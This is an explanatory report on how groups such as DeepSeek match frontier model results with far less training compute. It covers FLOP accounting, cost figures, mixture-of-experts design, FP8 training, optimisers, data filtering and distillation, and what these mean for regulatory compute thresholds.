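# Matching frontier AI results with far less training compute, and what that means for compute thresholds

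## What counts as reproducing a result, and how training compute is counted

In December 2024 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released a large language model named DeepSeek-V3. On 20 January 2025 it released DeepSeek-R1, which it made by training V3 further to write out long reasoning before each answer. R1 scored about as well on tests of mathematics and competitive programming as o1, OpenAI's first model of this kind, released a few months earlier. DeepSeek put the computing cost of training V3 at $5.576 million and later put the cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000, for a total of about $6 million. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) cites much higher estimates from the Stanford AI Index for leading American models, including $79 million for GPT-4 and $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Between 24 and 27 January the share price of the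 chip maker Nvidia fell by 17%. Taboga thinks investors read the low cost as news about future demand for chips, but he warns that he cannot separate its effect from that of other news in the same days.

Groups with far fewer chips now often match a leading laboratory's result on some test within months, and report using a small fraction of the training compute, meaning all the arithmetic that goes into setting a model's parameters. DeepSeek's models are the best-known case. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies to a model or its developer. If a group can match a regulated model with a tenth of the compute, its own model may fall below the threshold and still have the abilities that prompted the rule.

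### Counting the arithmetic

A language model consists mainly of parameters, billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input text into a prediction. It handles text in tokens, pieces about the length of a short word. One addition or multiplication is one floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is a total of such operations. (Chip makers quote FLOP per second, which is a speed.)

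Pre-training is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text from a broad data set. The result is a base model. Post-training is everything the developer does afterwards, including fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error against a reward. DeepSeek built R1 from V3's base model, using different post-training. It released both as open-weight models, meaning that it published their parameters, so anyone can download them and train them further, even without the original training data or code.

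For pre-training, the standard estimate needs two numbers:

C = 6 × N × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is roughly the number of FLOP per parameter per token. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. The training program then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much compute, or 4 more FLOP. Press (2025), in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics*, gives the same ratio as a rule of thumb, saying that the forward and backward passes together take about three times as much compute as the forward pass alone.

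V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it is a mixture of experts, a design in which only some of the parameters (the active ones) work on any given token. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens. N has to be the active count, because idle parameters do no arithmetic:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Anyone who put in all 671 billion parameters would get 6 × 10²⁵, eighteen times too much.

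Press independently estimated V3's training compute from the dimensions of the network and got 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations. The agreement is partly luck, because two differences in his method offset each other. He counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, which halves his total against the usual convention. He also includes attention, the step in which the model compares each token with others in the same text. The formula above has no term for attention, which makes up more than two-fifths of his count at the text length he assumes (32,000 tokens). On the usual convention, his figure would be 5.8 × 10²⁴. An estimate from 6 × N × D can therefore be off by nearly a factor of two for a model that trains on long texts. That is accurate enough to detect a tenfold difference in compute, but not to settle a case close to a legal limit.

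The other method is to calculate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, the chip's peak speed, and utilisation, which is the share of that peak speed reached in practice. Outsiders usually have to guess utilisation; AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about the near future of AI, uses 40%. For V3, the calculation can be reversed. DeepSeek reports 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chip, or about 10¹⁰ chip-seconds. Dividing 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by that gives about 330 trillion operations per second for each chip, close to the 300 trillion that Press assumes for a typical chip of 2025. So the model size, amount of data and chip hours in DeepSeek's report are at least consistent with each other.

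The *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body run by leading AI developers, accepts both methods but calls the formula more precise. Its version of the hardware method multiplies chip-days by peak speed, with no adjustment for utilisation. At 40% utilisation, the result would be two and a half times the actual number of operations. When developers save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them, the hardware method also counts repeated work that the formula leaves out. The Forum recommends excluding this work because it adds nothing to what the model can do. Chips have higher peak speeds for less precise number formats, so anyone using the hardware method needs to know which format the developer used. The Forum counts every operation equally, whatever its precision.

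The formula is hard to apply to reinforcement learning, because the chips spend much of their time producing answers for the program to grade. To train R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, DeepSeek had the model write 16 answers to each of 32 questions at every step, for 10,400 steps. That makes 5.3 million answers, each up to 32,768 tokens long at first and up to 65,536 later. The company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives the chip hours for this work but not the total number of tokens, so it is more practical to count hours. All of R1's post-training took 147,000 chip hours, about 5% of V3's total. If the chips did arithmetic at the same rate as in V3's training, that is 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP. The true number is probably lower, because chips tend to sit partly idle while a model generates text one token at a time.

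### What the 6 million dollars covers

DeepSeek's dollar figures are chip hours times an assumed rent of 2 dollars an hour.

| Item | H800 hours | Cost in dollars at 2 dollars an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3, official training | 2,788,000 | 5,576,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | 202,000 |
| Creating fine-tuning data for R1 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| R1, remaining training | 41,000 | 82,000 |
| V3 and R1 together | 2,935,000 | 5,870,000 |

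The cost figure for V3 is the rent for using 2,048 chips for about eight weeks, though nobody paid that rent as such. heise online's *DeepSeek*, a German press report on the real cost of V3, calls the rent hypothetical and says the total is probably a small part of what the company spent. The figure does not show what it costs to own such a cluster, or to keep it for the months before and after.

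The estimated dollar cost of the same training run also depends on the hourly rate assumed for the chips. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses 2.49 dollars an hour for the H100, from a cloud provider's April 2026 price list. The H800 is an export version of that chip. At that rate, training V3 would cost 6.9 million dollars. Press assumes 10,000 dollars per chip per year, mostly the purchase price spread over time. That is 1.14 dollars an hour, or 3.2 million dollars for the same number of hours. Comparisons in FLOP or chip hours avoid this problem, and comparisons in dollars across different years should at least state the rate.

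The table omits larger amounts. DeepSeek wrote that the V3 figure excludes earlier research and trial runs on designs, methods and data. The 147,000 hours for R1 exclude the company's earlier experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model, which used an older type of chip. *How DeepSeek Did It*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, reports that sceptics added salaries, the buying and labelling of data, and failed training runs to the list of omissions.

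The compute behind other models is the hardest item to count. DeepSeek used outputs from an early model of the R1 series in V3's post-training, and the 2.788 million hours appear not to include the training of that model. R1 then reused part of V3's fine-tuning data. DeepSeek also disclosed that some web pages in V3's pre-training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have absorbed some of their knowledge indirectly. The company says it did not add such text on purpose. No accounting method assigns V3 a share of OpenAI's training compute for this, and it is hard to see how one could.

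The $5.576 million figure is still a fair price for one training run by people who already knew what to run. *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, an early analysis in the Interconnects newsletter, warned that the numbers in circulation were "not yet true". It was then corrected to say that the fault lay with the public reaction, since DeepSeek had clearly stated what the figure excluded.

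### The final run and the research behind it

Among AI developers, OpenAI's spending on finding out what to run is the best known. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI and its use of compute, estimates that OpenAI spent about 5 billion dollars on research and development compute in 2024. About 500 million of that, or 10%, paid for the final training runs of models that OpenAI released, GPT-4.5 among them. The other 90% paid for development work of other kinds, including basic research, tests of how models improve with size, and the production of synthetic data. Epoch AI counted only the run that produced the released version as a final run, and not the "derisking runs", the experiments that prepare for it. It based the estimate on press reports of OpenAI's total spending and its own calculations of what each released model cost to train. Both inputs are uncertain, but the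 share spent on final runs would have to be five times the estimate to reach half.

Epoch AI has since noted the same pattern at other laboratories. Outsiders cannot tell whether it holds for DeepSeek. If it does, DeepSeek would have spent about $50 million on other computing in addition to the $5.6 million for V3.

If a result can be repeated with little compute, that is only weak evidence that it could have been discovered with little compute. Suppose a leader uses nine-tenths of its compute to find a recipe that works. A follower who learns the recipe can skip the dead ends and repeat the result with a fraction of the leader's total compute, without being any more efficient. Epoch AI draws this conclusion from its own figures.

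Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out a limit to this argument. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers with far less compute than the leaders, also use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs. If they could simply copy a finished recipe, most of their compute would probably go into the final run. Published information evidently does not remove their need to search for a recipe, although their search may still be much smaller in absolute terms than OpenAI's.

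Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which fits the sums above of 3.3 × 10²⁴ for V3's pre-training and at most a few per cent more for the rest. Its estimate for o1 is 4 × 10²⁵, which it calls speculative because OpenAI has published neither the size of the model nor the amount of data. Epoch AI assumes that o1 started from GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, and that its post-training took comparatively little compute. If the tenfold gap between R1 and o1 is real, it therefore comes almost entirely from their base models, and we can infer very little from it about how much compute OpenAI or DeepSeek used to teach a model to reason.

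The Frontier Model Forum wants developers to leave discarded branches and versions out of a model's compute count because nothing learned in them is explicitly part of the final model. This makes sense when the count is a proxy for capability, since an abandoned experiment does not make the finished model more capable. But a count that follows these rules doesn't measure how much compute it took to make a discovery.

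### Who the reproducers are

Academic groups were among the first to try to reproduce R1. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), written within weeks of the release, lists public projects by the language-processing group of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and by the start-up Hugging Face, whose project is called Open R1. Non-profits also take part, such as the Allen Institute for AI with its Olmo models. Such efforts predate reasoning models. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release.

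Other companies train their own large models on much smaller budgets than the leaders do. Epoch AI calls them "compute-poor", referring to a gap of about ten to one. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. DeepSeek is also in this group.

The budgets of these reproducers differ widely in size and in what they cover. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* collects the costs of several small projects, including DeepScaleR, which reports 3,800 hours on Nvidia's A100 chip (about 4,500 dollars), and Open-RS3, which reports only 96 hours on the weaker A40. Both began from a model that DeepSeek had already trained to reason, so their hours cover only the last step of training, while V3's 2.788 million hours cover training from scratch. The small projects' counts also differ in what they include. The hours that *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*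 gives for its own method include a search over settings and the selection of the best final version. Its figures for projects that published no hours were worked out from training scripts.

### Four meanings of reproduction

A group that announces it has matched a leading model may be claiming any of four things.

Reproducing a result may mean matching its score on one test. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes VibeThinker-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained at the Chinese internet company Sina Weibo. Post-training raised its score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, from 6.7 to 80.3, compared with 79.8 for the original R1. The model also beat R1 on two other competitions, by 74.4 to 70.0 and by 50.4 to 41.7. But the reported training cost of 7,800 dollars covers only post-training, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge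 a considerable gap between small and large models in general knowledge.

Matching a model across a broad range of abilities is a much larger claim. R1 comes fairly close to o1 by this standard, matching it in mathematics but falling well short on factual recall. The two are level on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition (79.8 for R1, 79.2 for o1), and nearly level on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge (90.8 and 91.8). R1 trails by 71.5 to 75.7 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and by 30.1 to 47.0 on SimpleQA, which tests recall of obscure facts. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble reaching the model from mainland China, so the scores don't come from a single team testing both models under the same conditions.

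Reproducing a method means following the same steps and getting the same effect, even if the final scores differ. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% when DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning alone. A university group that applies the published recipe to a small model and sees a similar rise has reproduced the method, even if its model scores far below R1. A model can also match another's scores without reproducing its method. OpenAI did not publish how it trained o1, so it isn't publicly known whether R1 reproduces o1's method or reaches similar scores by a different one.

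The last meaning is independence, which requires that the group could have reached the result even if the original model had never existed. Distillation, which is training one model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher), fails this test because it depends on the stronger model. DeepSeek fine-tuned its own small models on about 800,000 examples that it had prepared while making R1, so they needed little compute because most of the work had already gone into R1. VibeThinker's training also begins with a stage of distillation. A low compute figure for a student model correctly counts its own training, but it does not show that someone without a teacher could reach the same ability with that much compute.

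Independence is a matter of degree, and even a group that never uses the original model's outputs gets some help from it. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one laboratory has shown that something works, others know the effort is worth making. Within months of o1, several laboratories had their own reasoning models, some with several times less training compute.

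## Cheaper pre-training: model design, number formats, optimisers and data

By Epoch AI's estimates, almost all of the tenfold compute gap between R1 and o1 lies in their base models, so most of DeepSeek's saving must come from pre-training. A group that trains from scratch can cut costs by doing fewer operations, which lowers the FLOP count, or by doing the same operations faster and in less memory, which leaves the FLOP count unchanged.

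Mixtures of experts, better optimisers and better data all reduce the number of operations (FLOP) needed to train a model to a given performance. Eight-bit number formats and compressed attention memory save time and memory but leave the number of operations roughly unchanged.

### Mixture of experts

A language model is a stack of layers, each with an attention step followed by a feed-forward network that transforms each token separately. In an ordinary (dense) model, every token passes through the whole feed-forward network. A mixture of experts replaces that network with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token.

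DeepSeek-V3's router scores every expert for each token. It then activates 8 of 256 experts, while a shared expert processes every token (*Assembly of Experts*, 2025). The layer adds the chosen experts' outputs, weighted by their scores. Each token therefore uses 9 of 257 experts, or 3.5%, but V3's active parameters are 5.5% of its total because attention and some other parts of the model process every token.

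A dense model with V3's 671 billion parameters would need eighteen times as much arithmetic per token, but V3's saving is probably smaller than that, because mixtures of experts generally perform well below dense models with the same total size. An earlier DeepSeek model with 16 billion parameters, 2.8 billion of them active, performed about as well as a dense model with 7 billion. Its saving was therefore only 2.5-fold, even though it had almost six times as many total parameters as active ones.

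Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, define the saving in a way that avoids this mistake:

efficiency leverage = C(dense) ÷ C(mixture of experts), at equal loss

Loss is the model's average error in predicting the next token, and C is the training compute each design needs to reach it. The team, at the Chinese company Ant Group, trained over 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. In one series they kept the arithmetic per token constant and raised the number of experts from 2 to 256, so each token used a smaller share of them. The loss fell with each increase, down to the smallest share they tried (0.8%). The leverage also grew with the compute budget.

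They then tested their fitted formula on a larger model, Ling-mini-beta, which has 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.855 billion are active. It reached a slightly lower loss than a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters trained on the same trillion tokens, using about a seventh of the compute. A twentyfold ratio of total to active parameters therefore produced about a sevenfold saving in compute. Ant Group ran this comparison itself, on the pilot for its own Ling 2.0 series.

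Other estimates are much lower. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, reviewed the literature and settled on a factor of two. The two figures give very different dense equivalents for V3:

| Assumed saving | Dense model equal to V3 | Compute to train it on 14.8 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 74 billion parameters | 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
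| 7-fold | 259 billion parameters | 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 18-fold (naive) | 671 billion parameters | 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

V3 took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Tian and colleagues found that the leverage grows with compute, and if that trend continues to V3's scale, V3's saving could exceed a factor of seven. But V3's budget is about ten thousand times the largest in their main experiments, so this is a very long extrapolation. Only a dense model trained on V3's own data could establish the actual saving.

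A mixture of experts also needs more text. Formulas fitted by Tian and colleagues imply that the best use of 10²² FLOP is to train a mixture of experts on about 1.8 times as many tokens as a dense model, with correspondingly less computation per token. V3 fits this pattern, with 400 training tokens per active parameter, compared with the usual rule of thumb of about 20 per parameter. Press applies the rule to V3's total parameters instead and gets 13.4 trillion tokens, close to the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used. By his reckoning, V3 needs as much data as a very large model, even though its computation per token is that of a medium-sized one.

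Mixture-of-experts models have hardware requirements that a FLOP count doesn't measure. Every expert has to be in memory, even when the current token doesn't use it. *What Broke & Why* (2026) compares a dense model with 14 billion parameters to a mixture of experts with 30 billion, about 3 billion of them active. The mixture of experts needs less compute per token, but it takes more memory and is less stable in training. To generate text with V3, DeepSeek uses groups of at least 320 chips.

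The instability comes from the router. It can start sending most tokens to a few experts, which leaves the others untrained and their chips idle. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven loads, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable bonus that affects only which experts the router selects. After every training step, the bonus falls for overloaded experts and rises for underused ones.

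Tokens also have to travel between chips to reach their experts. DeepSeek set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for this traffic and arranged the work so that computing and communication overlapped almost completely. The formula 6 × N × D leaves out this communication, so a saving in FLOP can overstate the saving in chip hours. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (Dag, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula for its multilingual models and reports the overhead of routing and communication separately.

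### Eight-bit numbers and compressed attention memory

Most developers train in a 16-bit format called BF16. DeepSeek did most of V3's matrix multiplications in FP8, an 8-bit format, which in theory doubles their speed. The difficulty is rounding error, because an 8-bit number can take only 256 values.

The usual remedy is to scale a whole table of numbers so that the largest one just fits the format. A single extreme value then shrinks all the others towards zero, where rounding removes the differences between them. DeepSeek used a separate scale for every 128 activations (the intermediate values a model computes from its input) and every block of 128 by 128 parameters, so an extreme value reduced the precision of only its own group.

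DeepSeek found another source of error in the H800 chip, which keeps only about 14 bits of the running total when it adds up the products of 8-bit numbers. In a trial with sums of 4,096 products, this caused errors of up to nearly 2%. Its program therefore moves the partial total into a 32-bit format after every 128 products. Several sensitive parts of the model, including attention and the router, stay in 16 or 32 bits throughout, as does the master copy of the parameters.

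To check the result, DeepSeek trained two smaller mixture-of-experts models in both FP8 and BF16, one with 16 billion parameters on 1.33 trillion tokens and the other with 230 billion on about 0.9 trillion. The FP8 loss stayed within 0.25% of the BF16 loss, which DeepSeek regards as within the random variation between runs. This is unusually good evidence for a training technique, since the larger test model had a third of V3's parameters. But slightly less precision could make training fail. When DeepSeek used the coarser 128-by-128 blocks for one more group of values, training of the 16-billion-parameter model failed after about 300 billion tokens.

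V3's pre-training took 2.66 million chip hours. If 16-bit arithmetic had halved the speed of the entire run, it would have taken about 5.3 million. The true reduction is probably smaller, because FP8 doubles the speed only of matrix multiplication. Switching to FP8 doesn't change the number of operations, so it doesn't affect whether a training run exceeds a limit set in FLOP.

Latent attention saves memory. While a model generates text, each layer stores two lists of numbers, the keys and values, for every earlier token so that attention does not have to recalculate them. By Press's formula, an ordinary model with V3's width and 61 layers would store about 875,000 numbers per token, or 112 billion for a text of 128,000 tokens. Each layer of V3 instead stores one short list per token, plus a small set of numbers for the token's position, and rebuilds the keys and values from the short list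 when needed.

DeepSeek says this performs about as well as standard attention. It helps mostly when people use the model, because serving each user takes less memory. The gain in pre-training is small, because the program processes whole texts at once and doesn't need a growing store. DeepSeek even does a little extra arithmetic during pre-training, recalculating some of the expanded lists to save memory.

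### Optimisers

After each batch of text, the training program calculates how a small change to each parameter would affect the loss. An optimiser is the rule that turns this information into changes to the parameters. AdamW, long the standard choice, adjusts each parameter separately, based on that parameter's recent history. Muon, a newer optimiser, treats each matrix of parameters as a whole and evens out the update so that a few directions don't dominate it. This takes more computation per step but is intended to reduce the number of steps needed.

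The most favourable results would halve training compute. *Muon* (2025) reports that the Muon optimiser reaches any given loss with 48 to 52% of the FLOP that AdamW needs, and that the advantage grows slightly with model size. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) recommends Muon as a drop-in replacement for AdamW in industrial training.

In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and Ma (2025) suspected that many such claims rest on unfair comparisons. Every optimiser has settings, such as step size, and a new optimiser with carefully chosen settings easily beats an old one with poor settings. The researchers therefore tuned ten optimisers with equal care on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. The best new ones, a family that includes Muon, were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on the smallest models but only 1.1 times as fast on the largest, which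 saves 9% of the compute.

If that decline continued, little of the gain would remain at the size of V3. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) suggests that the decline may be avoidable. In its tests at 1.2 billion parameters, ordinary Muon again gained about 10%. A variant called MuonH, which holds the overall size of each parameter matrix constant, gained 20 to 30%, and more in longer runs. At 8 billion parameters, MuonH finished with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's. However, the researchers picked the settings for both runs by hand, so this result is open to the objection that Wen and colleagues raised.

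Comparing optimisers by FLOP or tokens also overstates Muon's advantage in small runs. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) timed Muon and AdamW on two small language models, and AdamW came out ahead on wall-clock time because Muon's own calculations took over half of the training time. The test used basic reference code on a single chip, so it does not cover large runs on many chips. Bad tuning also hurt Muon more than AdamW (13.7% against 7.5% on the paper's measure), which matters to a group that can do only a few trial runs.

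At 60 million parameters, models clearly learn more from each token when trained with Muon than with AdamW. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) tuned both optimisers and found that Muon's loss was lower by 0.03 to 0.20. On this evidence, a group training a large model today should expect its choice of optimiser to yield a gain of 10 to 30%, which is useful but accounts for little of a tenfold gap.

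### Better data

Under the formula C = 6 × N × D, the compute needed to train a model of a given size is proportional to the number of training tokens, D. If the model learns more from the average token, it needs fewer tokens and therefore less compute.

Developers raise the value of the average token mainly by filtering. OpenWebText, a public data set from 2019, contains about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. UltraFineWeb, from 2025, starts from scrapes of the whole web and keeps the pages that a small model, trained for the task, predicts would improve a language model.

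Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured how much better data and better training recipes have each reduced the compute needed for pre-training. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published training recipe and a public data set, then trained small models on combinations of these recipes and data sets. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, moving from the 2019 data to the 2025 data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12. Moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. Epoch AI's *the least understood driver of ai progress* also suggests that better data may account for most of the gains usually credited to algorithms.

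The factor of 12 depends on the test. The Pile, a data set that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did much worse in this experiment than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han think its specialised texts help little with everyday English multiple-choice questions. A test of programming would probably rank the data sets differently. Gundlach and colleagues cite a larger comparison, using 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP, in which one filtered data set reportedly gave a tenfold gain, but most older web data sets were within a factor of three of one another.

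Patel and Han, whose biggest runs used about 300,000 times less compute than V3, also give two reasons why filtering may matter less for large models. A small model has little capacity, so junk in its data crowds out something useful, whereas a large model may be able to absorb the junk and still learn the rest. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a developer with a large budget has to train the model on the same pages repeatedly, and the model learns less each time.

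Dag and colleagues put the effect of repetition into a formula:

effective tokens = U + (U ÷ r) × (1 − e^(−rR))

U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of extra passes through them, and r is a constant that sets how fast repeats lose value. The total never exceeds U × (1 + 1/r), however large R becomes. With this correction, the error in predicting a larger model's loss fell from 0.32 to 0.17.

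Synthetic data (text generated by a language model) might get round this limit. Patel and Han did not test it and regard its value as an open question. If a stronger model generates the data, training on it is also a form of distillation, and the saving depends partly on someone else's compute.

According to Epoch AI, Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size on several tests while training on a sixth as many tokens. For models of equal size, that means a sixth of the pre-training FLOP. But Olmo 3's training pipeline included distillation, so Epoch AI treats the factor of six as an upper bound on the gain. The figure combines the effects of better data and the teacher model, which are hard to separate.

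### Retraining GPT-2-style models

Comparisons between finished models mix up all of these changes. The changes are easier to separate when everyone aims at the same target. In modded-nanogpt, a public contest, entrants train a small model in the style of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, to a set loss. One track also fixes the model and the data, so entrants can change only the optimiser. On that track, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* reports that AdamW took 5,625 training steps to reach a loss of 3.279, while another standard baseline took 3,325. That is a speedup of 1.7, well above the 1.1 that Wen and colleagues found for the best optimisers at 1.2 billion parameters.

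Patel and Han's experiment covers both recipe and data, starting from GPT-2's recipe and a data set much like the one OpenAI used. Together, the 12-fold saving from data and the 3.7-fold saving from the recipe would be 44-fold if they multiplied. But when Patel and Han compared the full 2019 combination with the full 2025 one, the gain was 1.57-fold per year, or about 15-fold over the six years.

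Gundlach and colleagues found a similar shortfall among changes to the model and the optimiser. They removed modern components from a small language model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The individual gains, including the switch from an older type of network, multiply to 21.7, but the measured gain from all of them at once was 7.9. Two improvements often fix some of the same weakness, so the second adds less. Multiplying the most favourable claims for experts (7), data (12) and Muon (2) would give a 168-fold saving, but both experiments suggest that the real total would be far lower.

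Whether a gain persists in larger models depends on its source. The advantage of a mixture of experts grew with compute in Ant Group's tests, while that of new optimisers shrank in Wen and colleagues' tests. The FP8 number format still worked at 230 billion parameters. Nobody has run Patel and Han's data comparison at a large enough scale to show whether the gain persists. Patel and Han add that much research on model design aims instead to keep very large runs from breaking down. Leading laboratories could not use their compute at all without this work, though it saves small groups almost no compute.

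Leading laboratories can use these methods too. DeepSeek, for example, published its designs. As Epoch AI points out, a tenfold gap in compute remains tenfold if both sides adopt the same method. More efficient pre-training therefore better explains how a follower can match a model that a leader trained earlier with older methods than how it could keep up with the models the leader is training now.

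### The compute of documented open runs

*DeepSeek: Paradigm Shifts and Technical Evolution in Large AI Models*, by Xiong, Wang and colleagues, lists the parameters and training tokens of DeepSeek's earlier models. In 2026, Dag and colleagues published these counts for their multilingual model, and Marin, an open model-training project, published them for its 8-billion-parameter comparison of MuonH and AdamW. The last column estimates training compute as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. This leaves out attention and all post-training.

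| Model | Year | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's first large model | 2023 | 67 billion | 67 billion | 2 trillion | 8.0 × 10²³ |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 2024 | 236 billion | 21 billion | 8.1 trillion | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Ling-mini-beta | 2025 | 17.5 billion | 0.855 billion | 1 trillion | 5.1 × 10²¹ |
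| Marin comparison, each run | 2026 | 8 billion | 8 billion | 159 billion | 7.6 × 10²¹ |
| Multilingual model of Dag and colleagues | 2026 | 21.2 billion | 1.15 billion | 68.7 billion | 4.7 × 10²⁰ |

The two runs from 2026 were experiments to test methods, not attempts to match a leading model. Even the larger one used less than 1/400 of V3's compute.

DeepSeek used its efficiency gains to train on more text. V3 does 45% less arithmetic per token than the company's dense 2023 model, despite having ten times as many parameters. But DeepSeek trained V3 on more than seven times as much text, so total training compute rose fourfold.

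## Training on a stronger model's outputs

Leading laboratories can adopt a better optimiser or a cleaner data set as easily as their followers can. Distillation helps followers far more, because the developer of the strongest model has no stronger one to copy. Epoch AI finds distillation the most convincing explanation of how developers with little compute might keep up. The student model mainly saves the compute needed to search for good answers, because it starts with answers that such a search has already found. Reinforcement learning involves this kind of search, and according to the Hindustan Times, American developers now spend more than half of their computing resources on techniques related to it.

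### From prompts to a trained student

The developer first chooses prompts, usually mathematics, programming or science problems with known answers. The teacher then works through each one, and the developer stores the teacher's final answer and its reasoning trace, the written working that comes before the answer.

The traces are then filtered, usually by keeping only those whose final answer matches the known one (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, 2026). This rule does not check the working, so it also keeps traces that reach the right answer through a faulty step. Larger projects also select for quality and variety. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) lists several that did so when building large public collections of traces after R1 appeared, including OpenThoughts and Hugging Face's Open R1.

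Distillation can work well even without filtering out the teacher's wrong answers. In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025), Hu, Lu and colleagues had R1 answer 920 old competition problems once each and trained a student on every answer, including the 15% that were wrong. The student still improved greatly. Wrong traces can also be useful as examples of what to avoid. *Harnessing Negative Signals* (2026) describes a student with 1.5 billion parameters that learned from 131,000 traces, some correct and some wrong. It scored 83.1% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, level with DeepSeek's own student of that size, which was trained on 800,000 examples.

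In the last step the student trains on the prompts and traces. It learns to produce the working as well as the answer.

### Matching probabilities or matching text

At each position in a text, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. One form of distillation trains the student to reproduce the teacher's whole list. The usual measure of the mismatch is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

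KL(T‖S) = Σ P_T(v) × log(P_T(v) ÷ P_S(v))

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. P_T and P_S are the probabilities that the teacher and student give to v after the same preceding text. Suppose the teacher gives "so" 0.6, "but" 0.3 and "wait" 0.1, while the student gives them 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.42 + 0 − 0.14 = 0.28. It reaches zero only when the student's probabilities match the teacher's, so training raises the student's probability for "so" and lowers it for "wait" at the same time.

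This method needs the teacher's probabilities, and companies that sell access to a model often return only text. Even an open-weight teacher may be awkward to use, because model families cut text into tokens differently and their lists then don't line up. Most developers of reasoning models therefore use ordinary next-token training on the teacher's text:

L = −Σ log P_S(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens the teacher wrote. This is the same loss as in pre-training. If the teacher wrote "so", the student learns that "so" came next, but not that the teacher gave "but" a probability of 0.3. Averaged over enough teacher text, though, this loss differs from the Kullback-Leibler divergence over whole answers only by a constant that does not depend on the student, so the text holds the same information in a noisier form. Epoch AI considers the name "distillation"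 inaccurate for this second method, but it is now the usual name.

The direction of the divergence also matters. KL(T‖S) heavily penalises a student for giving a low probability to anything the teacher might write, so a small student has to spread its probability over more kinds of text than it can model well. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (Cui, Zhu et al., 2026) points to methods that use KL(S‖T) instead. This penalises the student for writing text that the teacher is unlikely to write, so the student can concentrate on the teacher's most likely answers.

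### Letting the teacher grade the student's attempts

A student model trained only on the teacher's traces learns to continue the teacher's text, but in use it has to continue its own. If it makes a mistake that the teacher would never make, it may have to continue from text unlike anything in those traces.

On-policy distillation trains the student on its own attempts. The student writes an answer, the teacher computes the probability it would have given to each token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The student gets a correction at every token, whereas reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers typically gives one score for a whole attempt. However, both models have to run throughout training. *Fast and Effective On-Policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* (2026) reports that the corrections are most informative near the start of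 an attempt, and that stopping each attempt early gave the same results with 2 to 40 times fewer training FLOP.

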